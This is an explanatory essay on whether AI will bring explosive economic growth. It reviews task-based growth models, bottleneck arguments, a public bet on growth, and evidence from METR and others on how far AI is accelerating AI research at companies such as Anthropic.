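Y is the output of houses, D is the amount of design work, C is the amount of construction work and σ is the elasticity of substitution between them. When σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so the design term shrinks towards zero as D grows. Beyond some point, extra design hardly matters. With σ at 0.5 the exponent is −1, and the formula becomes:

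Y = 2 / (1/D + 1/C)

The economy starts with 100 designers and 100 builders, who each do one unit of work a year. AI then makes the designers more productive, while the builders work as before.

| Design | Construction | Output | Design's share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 200 | 100 | 133 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 182 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 198 | 1% |
| Unlimited | 100 | 200 | 0% |

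Even free and unlimited design only doubles output. If the designers, who now have nothing to do, become builders, construction rises to 200 and output to 400. But 400 is a ceiling, and from there output grows only as fast as construction improves. If σ were 1 or above, there would be no ceiling.

### Infinite software

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, derive a general rule for what happens when some tasks become free. If those tasks account for a share s of spending, then:

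new output / old output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2 percent of US GDP. With σ at 0.5, unlimited free software would make the country about 2 percent richer. The gain would be less than 1 percent with σ at 0.3 and about 6 percent with σ at 0.75. Jones and Tonetti also consider a much larger case, in which AI becomes infinitely good at half of all paid work, which accounts for a third of GDP. With σ at 0.3, GDP would rise by slightly less than a fifth.

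These small numbers depend on the rule's assumption that the output of every other task stays fixed, which means the people whose work became free do nothing else. If they all moved to the remaining tasks and were as productive there as everyone else, the exponent would be 1/(1−σ), and the gain in the larger case would be 78 percent. Spread over 15 years, that would add almost 4 percentage points to annual growth. The true figure would lie somewhere in between, because people need time to retrain, as an accountant would to become an electrician.

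The 2 percent in the software example also covers only the tasks that software does now. It leaves out the chance that cheap software will take over tasks that people do, which is where most of the excitement about it comes from.

### Where the money goes

In the table, spending on design falls from half of the total to almost nothing as design gets cheaper. The economist William Baumol described this pattern in the 1960s. When factories become more productive, wages rise, and orchestras and schools must also raise pay or lose staff. Their output per worker has hardly changed, so their prices go up. People keep buying their services, so spending moves towards whatever is hardest to improve. Aghion and colleagues apply this to AI and suggest that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is essential and hard to improve.

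Computers' falling share of income fits this pattern. In Jones and Tonetti's data for US private business, that share dropped from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent.

AI's share of income might not fall as computers' share did. Better machines reduce capital's share when they keep doing the same tasks, but raise it when they take over new ones. In the data that Jones and Tonetti use, capital's total share rose from 33 percent in 2000 to 42 percent in 2023, even as the part going to computers shrank.

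### What automation has contributed since 1950

Jones and Tonetti use a task-based model to estimate how much of past growth came from automation. In the model, a firm uses people or machines for each task, whichever is cheaper. Machines and people can improve at different rates at each task, and a separate term covers other sources of TFP growth, such as better products.

A firm switches from a worker to a machine when the two cost the same, so it saves no money on the day it switches. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine improves much faster than the worker would have. One could therefore argue that the switch itself contributed nothing.

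To measure that gain, Jones and Tonetti needed to know which tasks machines had taken over and when, but no statistical agency records this. They turned to ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that searches for sources and compiles reports. In a step they call "heroic", they used it to list 100 or more essential tasks for each industry, such as engine assembly in car making, and to estimate how far firms had automated each one in each decade. Each task had to be one that people could do and that firms already did in 1950.

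They also had to assume that the tasks firms automate at any time use, on average, at least as much labour as the tasks that remain. They defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that what is hard for people is easy for machines. Evolution made people good at walking and seeing but not at long calculations, so calculation takes people a lot of time, and machines took it over early.

For US private business from 1950 to 2023, the estimate works like this:

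1. The share of tasks that machines do rose from about 33 to 81 percent. People's share shrank by 1.7 percent a year.
2. The same workforce could concentrate on fewer tasks. With σ at 0.3, this alone would raise labour's productivity by 1.7/0.7, or 2.4 percent a year.
3. Labour's productivity, adjusted for its share of income, actually grew by 2.3 percent a year. That leaves −0.1 points for people getting better at particular tasks and for all other improvements together.
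4. TFP grew by 1.2 percent a year, so machines must account for all of it. They earned about 35 percent of income, which means they improved at their tasks about 3.6 points a year faster than people did at theirs.

Jones and Tonetti then ask what would have happened if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, but the existing machines had improved as fast as they actually did. Machines' share of income would have fallen to almost zero, and their improvement would soon have added almost nothing to growth. At least 87 percent of TFP growth would have disappeared. In car making, retail and software, where they freeze automation in 1987, the loss is 50 to 57 percent, and in the computer industry it is 20 percent.

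The 87 percent estimate is very uncertain. It falls to 57 percent if σ is 0.1 and rises to 134 percent if σ is 0.5, in which case TFP would have fallen without automation. It is even more sensitive to ChatGPT's answers. If machines had taken over tasks at half the estimated rate, they would have improved only 0.1 points a year faster than people, and nearly all TFP growth would have come from other sources. Jones and Tonetti give no figure for lost growth in that case. Also, if nobody could have automated anything new after 1950, inventors would probably have worked on different things.

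The numbers have also changed between drafts. A summary of a February talk, Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), attributes "around half" of past growth to automation. Jones and Tonetti's January draft estimated that machines improved at least 5 points a year faster, while the March draft, using a slightly different comparison, says at least 3. The general finding seems more believable than any of the figures: growth came from using improving machines on more tasks, so it depended on how quickly the list of human tasks shrank.

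### Two simulations of the future

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Part of output pays for research, new ideas improve the machines, and better machines take over more tasks in both production and research. They assume that research gets harder at roughly its historical rate (β = 3) and keep σ at 0.3.

In one simulation of the model, machines improve as fast as they have in private business as a whole, and in the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

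| March 2026 draft | History continues | Whole economy like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' improvement, compared with people's | 3.6 points a year faster | 9.5 points a year faster |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth later | 2.5% by 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Eventual result | Very slow rise towards 19% | Singularity around 2060 |

Growth accelerates in both. In the historical case, income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant. (That doesn't quite fit with growth of 2.5 percent by 2075, since it would require growth to pass 2.5 percent by about 2060. The draft is marked as preliminary.)

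Long-run growth also depends on whether some tasks will always need people. If 3 percent of tasks always do, growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. If machines take over every task, growth explodes even in the historical case. But the historical paths are almost identical for the first 75 years, so economists who disagree about whether some work will always need people could still make nearly the same forecast for 2080.

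Even in the computer case, the explosion takes about 40 years. It also starts from growth of 4.2 percent around 2020, roughly twice the actual US rate. If the break with the past came in 2030 instead, the same path would reach the singularity closer to 2070.

Growth is somewhat faster in later versions. In Jones's slides from May 2026, it rises to 13 percent in the computer case, which he now calls "Moore's Law Everywhere" after the steady doubling of transistors on a chip. In the historical case it reaches 3 percent, compared with 2.9 percent in the March draft. A blog post from July, *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), gives 2040 as the date for the 13 percent and reports that the draft behind it uses a σ of 0.2.

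Jones thinks growth could explode, but slowly. In his article published that summer, he writes that growth could exceed 5 percent a year if AI eventually automates nearly all the weak links. The Chinese site Huxiu translated the article as *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026). According to a note to the article, Jones has been on leave from Stanford since 30 June 2026 as a paid employee of Anthropic, which approached him after the article had reached proofs.

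### Weak links inside research

If AI could do all research, the resulting feedback might overwhelm bottlenecks elsewhere. But research also consists of tasks. Benjamin Jones, who wrote the 2019 paper on AI and growth with Aghion and Charles Jones, examined this in a 2025 paper. As Charles Jones and Tonetti summarise it, bottlenecks may limit AI's effect on growth even when it automates research and development. Benjamin Jones too uses cost shares, but for the production of ideas.

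Suppose AI does half of research, measured by cost, infinitely well, and σ is 0.5. By the rule for free tasks, research output doubles if scientists keep putting the same effort into the other half, and quadruples if they all move to it. In the ideas production function with β at 3, a lasting fourfold rise in research effort eventually makes technology about 59 percent better than it would have been. That is a very large gain from any one invention, but it is a level effect, because growth then returns to its old rate.

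Jones gives the example of inverting a matrix, a long calculation that computers do almost instantly. A person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. That may change, because choosing hypotheses is also cognitive work that an AI system could learn. Clinical trials and experiments that take months look like more durable bottlenecks, and computing power may be the scarce input in AI research itself.

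### Five assumptions and a bet

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, make the broadest version of the case. Both economists expect AI's abilities to keep exploding, and they agree that a textbook growth model can produce explosive growth. They still consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline. In their view, double-digit growth requires five things to be true together:

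1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy, beyond software and office work.
2. People keep spending heavily on what machines produce. If they spend their gains on things that machines can't fully produce, Baumol's effect slows growth.
3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the value.
5. AI automates research and development, and technology improves explosively as a result.

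The second assumption applies the weak-link argument to what buyers want. Moll and Imas list messy jobs, scarce physical inputs and "relational goods", which people value partly because a person provides them, as weak links. A live concert is one example, because the audience wants a human musician even if a robot could play every note. Imas's *What will be scarce?* predicts that workers will move into such services as they once moved off farms, which had employed 40 percent of Americans.

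A list of conditions that must all hold can make an outcome look less likely than it is. Five independent assumptions with a 70 percent chance each would all hold only 17 percent of the time. But these five are closely related, because AI that could automate most of the economy could probably automate much of research too. The fifth may not be necessary, since an economy of cheap machines that do all the work can grow by 20 percent a year without any research. The argument depends mostly on the first two assumptions.

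Jones points out that weak links could also let AI do harm faster than it does good, because breaking one link can disable a whole chain. Economic growth depends on every link working, so a hacker can do harm by disrupting only the payment system.

Moll has bet money on his view. The *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms, which the parties agreed to on X in August. Moll and Andrew Ho win unless, in some quarter before the end of 2033, US real GDP per person is at least 15 percent above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. Using the earlier peak means that a rebound from a recession doesn't count. If official statistics ever include AI systems in the population, the bet will still count only humans.

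The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen took the other side, staking $60,000 against $240,000. Moll himself staked $40,000 against MacAskill's $10,000, and Imas is not part of the bet. At these odds, the bet favours Moll's side only if the chance of such growth is below 20 percent. But the article makes a stronger claim than the bet tests. Growth of 12 percent in 2036 would prove the article wrong, yet Moll would still win. The same would be true if growth followed the faster of Jones's simulations, which reaches 13 percent only in 2040.

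### Would AI automate the last tasks faster?

Dominic Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) responds to an early draft of Jones and Tonetti's paper, in which output was only 4 percent higher by 2040. Coey accepts the model as an account of the past but sees nothing in it specific to AI. Its pace of automation is based on decades when no machine could learn general skills. In the model, new ideas improve machines equally on all tasks, although inventors would have strong reasons to concentrate on the bottlenecks. The model also has no separate feedback from better AI to AI research, and no "digital workers" whose number could grow through investment.

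The point about inventors is weaker than the others. Expensive human tasks have always attracted inventors, so the historical rate of automation already reflects their efforts. Coey needs a reason to think that AI makes the hardest tasks easier to automate than they used to be. The July blog post offers one. Its author argues that AI crossed a threshold about ten years ago, when systems began to transfer what they learned from one task to another, and that Jones and Tonetti's data end too early to show the effect. He expects robots that can do general work as well as a typical person by around 2030, and growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. Jones and Tonetti think that some tasks, such as rewiring a renovated building or helping a confused patient with dementia through the night, will probably stay with people for at least several decades.

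Bottlenecks weaken growth by making each additional AI worker matter less, just as extra design stopped adding houses. Davidson and colleagues call this "endogenous dampening". Fast enough automation can overcome it, because the extra workers then always have something useful to do. Jones and Tonetti's computer simulation produces the same result with a σ of only 0.3.

How quick is quick enough? When machines are plentiful, capital's share is stable and people don't get better at the tasks they keep, Jones and Tonetti's model implies:

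growth of output per person ≈ rate at which human tasks disappear / (1 − σ)

The table shows the share of the remaining human tasks that machines would have to take over each year to sustain a given growth rate.

| Growth per year | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.6% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 7.3% | 6.5% | 4.7% |
| 30% | 18.9% | 16.8% | 12.3% |

Jones and Tonetti estimate that the historical rate of automation is 1.7 percent a year for private business and 4.2 percent for the computer industry, the fastest in their data. With σ at 0.3, Moll and Imas's 4 to 5 percent growth would need a rate of about 3 percent across the whole economy. Growth of 10 percent would need automation about one and a half times as fast as in the computer industry, and growth of 30 percent would need it more than four times as fast. At 30 percent growth, the work left to people would halve about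 every four years, compared with about every forty years in private business historically.

Bottlenecks exist only if σ is below 1. Jones and Tonetti cite studies that put the elasticity between capital and labour at 0.3 to 0.7, and they argue that σ between tasks must be lower still, because those estimates also include the effect of firms switching tasks from people to machines. If they are right, the exact value of σ matters less than the pace of automation. Raising σ from 0.2 to 0.5 cuts the pace of automation needed for 30 percent growth by about a third, while the two sides disagree about the actual pace by a factor of ten.

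Tasks that stay with people permanently would cap output, but the economy could grow very fast before reaching that limit. If people's share of tasks fell from 19 to 5 percent and everyone moved into the remaining tasks, the same formula gives an almost sevenfold rise in output per person, equivalent to about seven years of growth at 30 percent or twenty years at 10 percent. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports a similar burst from the GATE model, where growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI does only 30 percent of tasks. With GATE's σ of about 0.6, free AI labour in 30 percent of tasks could raise output roughly 2.4-fold, equivalent to about five years of growth at 20 percent.

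Evidence about how quickly the last tasks are automated is mostly anecdotal. Jones recalls that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because they do much besides reading scans. Driverless cars completed a desert race organised by the US defence research agency DARPA in 2005, and more than twenty years later people still do most of the driving. Both examples began with narrow systems that learned one job at a time, a limitation that the optimists think AI has since overcome. The only estimates of the pace of automation across the whole economy are those that Jones and Tonetti got from ChatGPT. These are averages over ten years or more, so a sharp increase since 2023 would not yet show.

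## Is AI speeding up AI research enough to sustain itself?

If AI has begun to take over human tasks faster than earlier machines did, the companies that develop it should notice first, because they use their newest models and much of their work is programming, which AI does well. By late 2026 there was good evidence that AI was speeding up its own development, but it was much less clear whether the speed-up could continue without ever more researchers and chips.

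Faster progress doesn't necessarily sustain itself. Suppose AI becomes 1 percent better, and its extra help with research leads to a further improvement of half a percent. That leads to another quarter of a percent, and so on, for a total of 2 percent. If a company adds researchers and chips at a steady rate, progress eventually becomes twice as fast as it would be without AI's help. But if the company stops adding them, progress slows, because each round of improvement is half the size of the last. If each round were three quarters the size of the last, progress would be four times as fast as without AI's help, but it would still slow once the company stopped adding researchers and chips.

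*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for AI progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers or computing power. This requires each improvement to lead to a larger one, which might not happen even if research were fully automated. The acceleration could also stop after a few years, when something it depends on runs short.

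### Three responses and a threshold

Tom Cunningham, who led the work, is at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. He and his colleagues track software efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computing power to train a model to a given level. Training a model to the level of GPT-2 took about 700 times less computing power in 2026 than in 2019. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration multiplies three responses:

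return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to software efficiency > 1

Each response is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 percent.

1. The return to research is the eventual rise in software efficiency from 1 percent more research effort. It is the same ratio, λ/β, that Eth and Davidson call r. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort. Efficiency had been tripling every year, according to a 2024 estimate, and AI companies' staff and chips had also roughly tripled each year. The return is therefore about 1.
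2. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. Each doubling of the computing power used in training adds about 4.5 points. They assume that doubling software efficiency adds as much. In the units of the condition, this response is 6.5.
3. Nobody has measured how strongly research effort responds to AI capability.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask how large the unknown response would have to be:

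1 × 6.5 × (rise in research effort per index point) > 1

rise in research effort per index point > 1 / 6.5 = 0.15

For AI progress to sustain itself, each extra point on the index must raise research effort by at least 15 percent. Two successive Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, differ by one point, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make the company's research 15 percent more productive. At that rate, the 4.5 points added by a doubling of software efficiency would nearly double research effort, which would be about enough for the next doubling.

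To estimate the actual response, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. In early 2025 it was unclear whether AI helped programmers at all, and an experiment by Joel Becker and colleagues found that it made experienced programmers less productive. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, well below 15 percent. At 9 percent, each improvement in software leads to another a little more than half as large. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the acceleration is not yet self-sustaining, though the feedback seems to be getting stronger.

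### How firm are the 15 and the 9?

The threshold depends on how fast software efficiency has been growing, and estimates differ widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Anson Ho and colleagues (2025), put the growth at about sixfold a year, not threefold. Cunningham and colleagues do not work out that case, but sixfold growth in efficiency with threefold growth in effort would give a return to research of ln 6 / ln 3, or 1.63. The threshold would then fall to 1 / (1.63 × 6.5), or about 9 percent, which almost closes the gap between it and their estimate.

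The table repeats the calculation for other growth rates. Only the first row comes from Cunningham and colleagues.

| Software efficiency, growth per year | Research effort, growth per year | Rise in effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 times | 15% |
| 6 times | 3 times | 9% |
| 10 times | 3 times | 7% |
| 6 times | 6 times | 15% |
| 10 times | 6 times | 12% |

The last two rows matter because research effort has also been growing faster. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI programmers had grown 100-fold in six months. If growth in total research effort has sped up as much as growth in software efficiency, the threshold is still 15 percent.

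The estimate of 9 percent is probably too high for the period it covers. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes the survey behind that figure as "mostly capturing vibes". Other evidence suggests a smaller gain. In a METR (2026) survey published in May, technical workers typically said that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2, although they thought they worked three times as fast. In July, METR (2026) looked at reports that Anthropic's engineers were producing eight times as much code. Under a standard formula, that would mean 2.8 times as much research if coding had taken half of a researcher's time and the code is as good as before.

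Researchers' time is also only part of research effort. If it accounts for a third of that effort, in line with Ho and Whitfill's estimate of research budgets, making researchers four times as productive multiplies total effort by only 1.6, or 3 percent per point.

But the response in recent months could be much stronger than the average since early 2025. Cunningham and colleagues point out that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The next few points on the index could also help researchers more than the last few did.

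### A doubled pace at Anthropic

The best evidence on recent months comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

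The figure comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's central estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that unreleased models helped raise the estimate from an earlier 1.7, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

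METR guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause, as Lorica (2026) also reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR thought other factors had probably contributed more in late 2025. One may be the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three of four measures and linked it to these models. A single invention of that kind can speed up progress for a while even if AI does not help with research.

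Outsiders can't check the 80 percent figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of software progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic's reason was that this evidence could help other developers. METR's judgement deserves some weight because it took no payment and was free to say where redactions affected its conclusions, but METR itself called the figure substantially uncertain.

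Karthik Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, thinks the AI share is too high in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026). When a company's researchers suddenly have more ideas to test, the company has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments, separate from the power it uses to train its final models. Tadepalli calculates that the AI share falls below half once this extra power counts as a separate cause. If so, Anthropic could not have kept up the same pace with a fixed supply of chips.

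Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, draws a more dramatic conclusion. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that researchers must have sped up far more than twofold:

1. Overall progress comes from better software and from more computing power for training. If only software sped up, it must have sped up 2 to 3 times to double the total.
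2. Software progress needs both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally and experiments did not speed up, researchers must have become 4 to 9 times as productive, the square of 2 to 3.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the gain by now must be larger still, perhaps tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report about a twelvefold gain from internal models. Cotra says that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

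Her third step also shows why a doubled pace could fade. AI's help has to keep growing just to hold the new pace, and it has to grow faster to raise it. If the gain in staff productivity really rose from fourfold to twelvefold, its significance depends on how much the models improved in the meantime. To exceed 15 percent per index point, that tripling would have to come within about eight points, or about four if researchers account for only half of research effort, as Cotra assumes. Nobody has published the figures needed to tell whether it did, and the two reports of staff productivity may not be comparable.

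The pace of progress would about double if each improvement led to another half as large, and Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of 9 percent implies a ratio close to that. The agreement is loose, since the acceleration is only a year old and its long-run pace is unknown, but it means that METR's finding and Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion can both be right.

Anthropic's safety policy also has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is met if the company finds that AI has doubled the pace of progress or expects that it will. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In an amended securities filing of 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold for dramatic acceleration, based on what it expected from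 future models. Because this threshold concerns only the pace of progress, a company could pass it and still depend on buying more chips every year.

### Longer tasks and better predictions

METR also measures the length of the tasks that an AI model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long they would take a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on mostly software tasks, compared with earlier estimates of four to seven months. The length was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks. A constant doubling time means a constant growth rate, so the evidence for acceleration is the fall in the doubling time.

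*Perplexity and Intelligence* (OpenAI, 2026) reports pretraining loss, which measures how badly a language model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. Pretraining is the stage in which developers train a model to predict text, before it learns to follow instructions. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the size of a training run, would suggest a slowdown.

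This is striking evidence of faster progress, since pretraining is close to the core of AI research. But the record covers one company and less than a year of rapid improvement, and the loss alone does not show how much of the improvement came from AI's help rather than from larger training runs or people's new ideas.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave some evidence on that division in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He wrote that better algorithms had contributed most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. He also wrote that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, and that outsiders had usually overestimated how much computing power those models took. If so, outside researchers have credited computing power with some gains that came from software, and software efficiency has grown faster than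 they thought. That would favour the lower thresholds in the table. Kaplan still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

### Doing more tasks, and doing them cheaply

Cunningham and colleagues' condition includes a response that nobody has measured. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) instead derives a condition from observable trends. He separates gains in capability, where AI can do a larger share of research tasks, from gains in efficiency, where the same chips do more work on the tasks AI can already do.

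Suppose a company has 100 human researchers and research tasks are poor substitutes for each other, with an elasticity of 0.5. The table shows its research output, measured in human researchers.

| Amount of AI work available | AI can do 50% of tasks | AI can do 90% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to 100 researchers | 200 | 200 |
| Equal to 1,000 researchers | 364 | 1,099 |
| Unlimited | 400 | 10,000 |

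If AI can do only half of the tasks, even unlimited AI work raises output no further than 400. If there is only a little AI work, being able to spread it over more tasks adds nothing. A software-driven explosion, in which progress accelerates with fixed chips and staff, therefore requires both kinds of progress to be fast enough:

efficiency return = λη / β > 1

capability return = λμ / ((1 − σ)β) > 1

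When AI technology improves by 1 percent, each chip can do η percent more work, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ percent. The other symbols mean the same as before, except that σ is now measured between research tasks. Both returns work like Eth and Davidson's r, but the efficiency return measures doublings in the amount of AI work, and the capability return measures doublings in the ceiling that human tasks set.

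The condition depends on the speed of automation through μ, so it can hold even if AI never takes over the last task. Tadepalli estimates this speed from METR's data on task length and from how long people take on different tasks. His central estimates are 3.45 for the capability return (range 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for the efficiency return (range 0.45 to 2.52). When he repeatedly drew the uncertain inputs at random, both conditions held in 49 percent of draws.

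The lower return sets the long-run pace, and at 1.07 each doubling of cumulative research would raise the growth rate of AI technology by only about 5 percent. Much depends on how fast efficiency is growing, and published estimates of that differ tenfold. An explosion happened in none of the cases where efficiency growth was in the slowest fifth and in 85 percent of those where it was in the fastest fifth. If Kaplan's account holds for the industry as a whole, the faster estimates look more believable.

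Tadepalli's model includes the computing power that runs AI researchers but leaves out the power needed to test their ideas and train new models. Allowing for a shortage of computing power for either purpose would lower his 49 percent figure, so that figure is not an estimate of the chance of an explosion.

### Computing power for experiments and training

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 percent of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and only 10 percent for training final models. If AI produces many more ideas but researchers can't run more experiments, the extra ideas may have to wait to be tested.

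Whitfill and Wu estimated how well thinking can replace experiments from how four AI companies divided their spending between staff and chips from 2014 to 2024. When they counted total computing power, the elasticity of substitution was 2.58. Companies had moved strongly towards chips as chips became cheaper, so staff and chips looked like good substitutes. When they instead counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, the elasticity was −0.10, effectively zero. Those experiments had become more expensive as models grew, yet companies did not replace them with extra staff.

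The first estimate implies that many more AI researchers could keep progress accelerating with a fixed supply of chips, while the second implies that they would soon run out of useful work. Whitfill and Wu lean towards the second but are not very confident in it, because some of their data are guesses.

New software may also need large training runs to be of any use. Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that software efficiency had improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest training runs but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme formula:

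capability = (the smaller of software quality and training power) × training power

If software quality and computing hardware are both 100, capability is 10,000. Doubling software quality alone leaves capability at 10,000, while doubling both raises it to 40,000. Breakthroughs in software research would then achieve little until someone built more data centres.

The calibration uses 6.5 on the assumption that better software helps as much as more computing power. If better software helped only half as much when computing power was fixed, each index point would have to raise research effort by about 31 percent instead of 15, and the estimate of 9 percent would be far too low. This uncertainty is as large as the one about software growth and works in the opposite direction.

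Cunningham and colleagues reasonably reply that developers may have found methods that suit large training runs because they expected to build ever larger ones. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers would have reason to look for methods that work at a fixed size, as university laboratories already do. Nobody knows how many such methods remain to be found.

### Progress that stays narrow

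The feedback loop requires only that AI get better at improving AI software. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with that work, from broad ones, which raise output in the rest of the economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate while GDP growth barely changed.

This could easily happen because of how developers train their models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and learns from the ones that succeed. This works best when a computer can check the result, as it can in programming and mathematics but not in choosing a research direction. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

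Even within AI research, the gains from fast progress on one part can run out. Suppose two steps of training each use half of the computing power, and AI reduces what one of them needs to almost nothing. Efficiency nearly doubles, but the other step now uses almost all the computing power still needed, so the gains stop until AI can improve that step too. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt.

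METR saw a similar pattern when it paid for AI systems to speed up the training of a small language model. The systems found cheap improvements quickly, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per attempt. Human contributors could keep finding improvements at about $2,500 for each 1 percent of extra speed. METR published those results in July 2026, and AI systems may already be able to make more progress before levelling off. By November, Kinniment and colleagues found that public models usually matched or beat skilled people on METR's coding and optimisation tasks.

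Narrow progress could also spread to other kinds of work. An AI system that only tries to raise test scores might discover how to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with messy jobs that have little training data. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, but Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

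If the software feedback remains too weak on its own, the economic feedback loop could make up the difference. A single company can use revenue from better models to buy more chips long before AI visibly affects GDP. This loop is slower than the software loop because data centres take time to build, and local opposition stopped at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026. AI companies' revenue has been growing about threefold a year, but most of their spending still comes from outside investment, so the supply of chips for AI research currently depends more on investors' expectations of future earnings than on earnings to date.

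## What growth do economists, AI developers and investors expect?

Most economists expect US growth to stay close to its recent rate, even if AI improves very quickly. Several leading figures at AI companies think growth could reach 10 percent a year or more. Investors have put large sums into AI, but economists who studied bond prices found little sign that investors expected growth to speed up sharply.

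### A survey with three scenarios

The most detailed evidence on economists' views comes from the survey that Karger and colleagues ran from October 2025 to February 2026. They invited economists who work on AI or growth, along with Nobel laureates and other well-known economists. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies that build leading AI models and from US policy institutes, 38 "superforecasters", who have excellent records in forecasting contests, and 401 members of the public.

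The survey took eight hours on average, and about 3 percent of the invited experts finished it. Two of the 69 economists came from the well-known group. Karger and colleagues adjusted the economists' answers for experience and region, which changed the results little, but such adjustments can't show whether people willing to spend a day on AI forecasts think differently from those who declined.

Respondents gave probabilities for three scenarios of what AI could do by 2030, then forecast the economy in each. AI counted as able to do something only if it could do it as cheaply and reliably as people do today.

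| Scenario for 2030 | Examples of what AI can do | Economists' average probability | Their median forecast of GDP growth, 2025–2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day | 39% | 2.0% a year |
| Moderate | Almost all such jobs that take five days; driving anywhere people can | 47% | 2.6% |
| Rapid | Most mental and physical work better than people; years of research in months or days | 14% | 3.3% |

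AI may already have passed the slow scenario in software, since public models can complete day-long tasks in METR's tests, although those tasks are tidier than freelance jobs.

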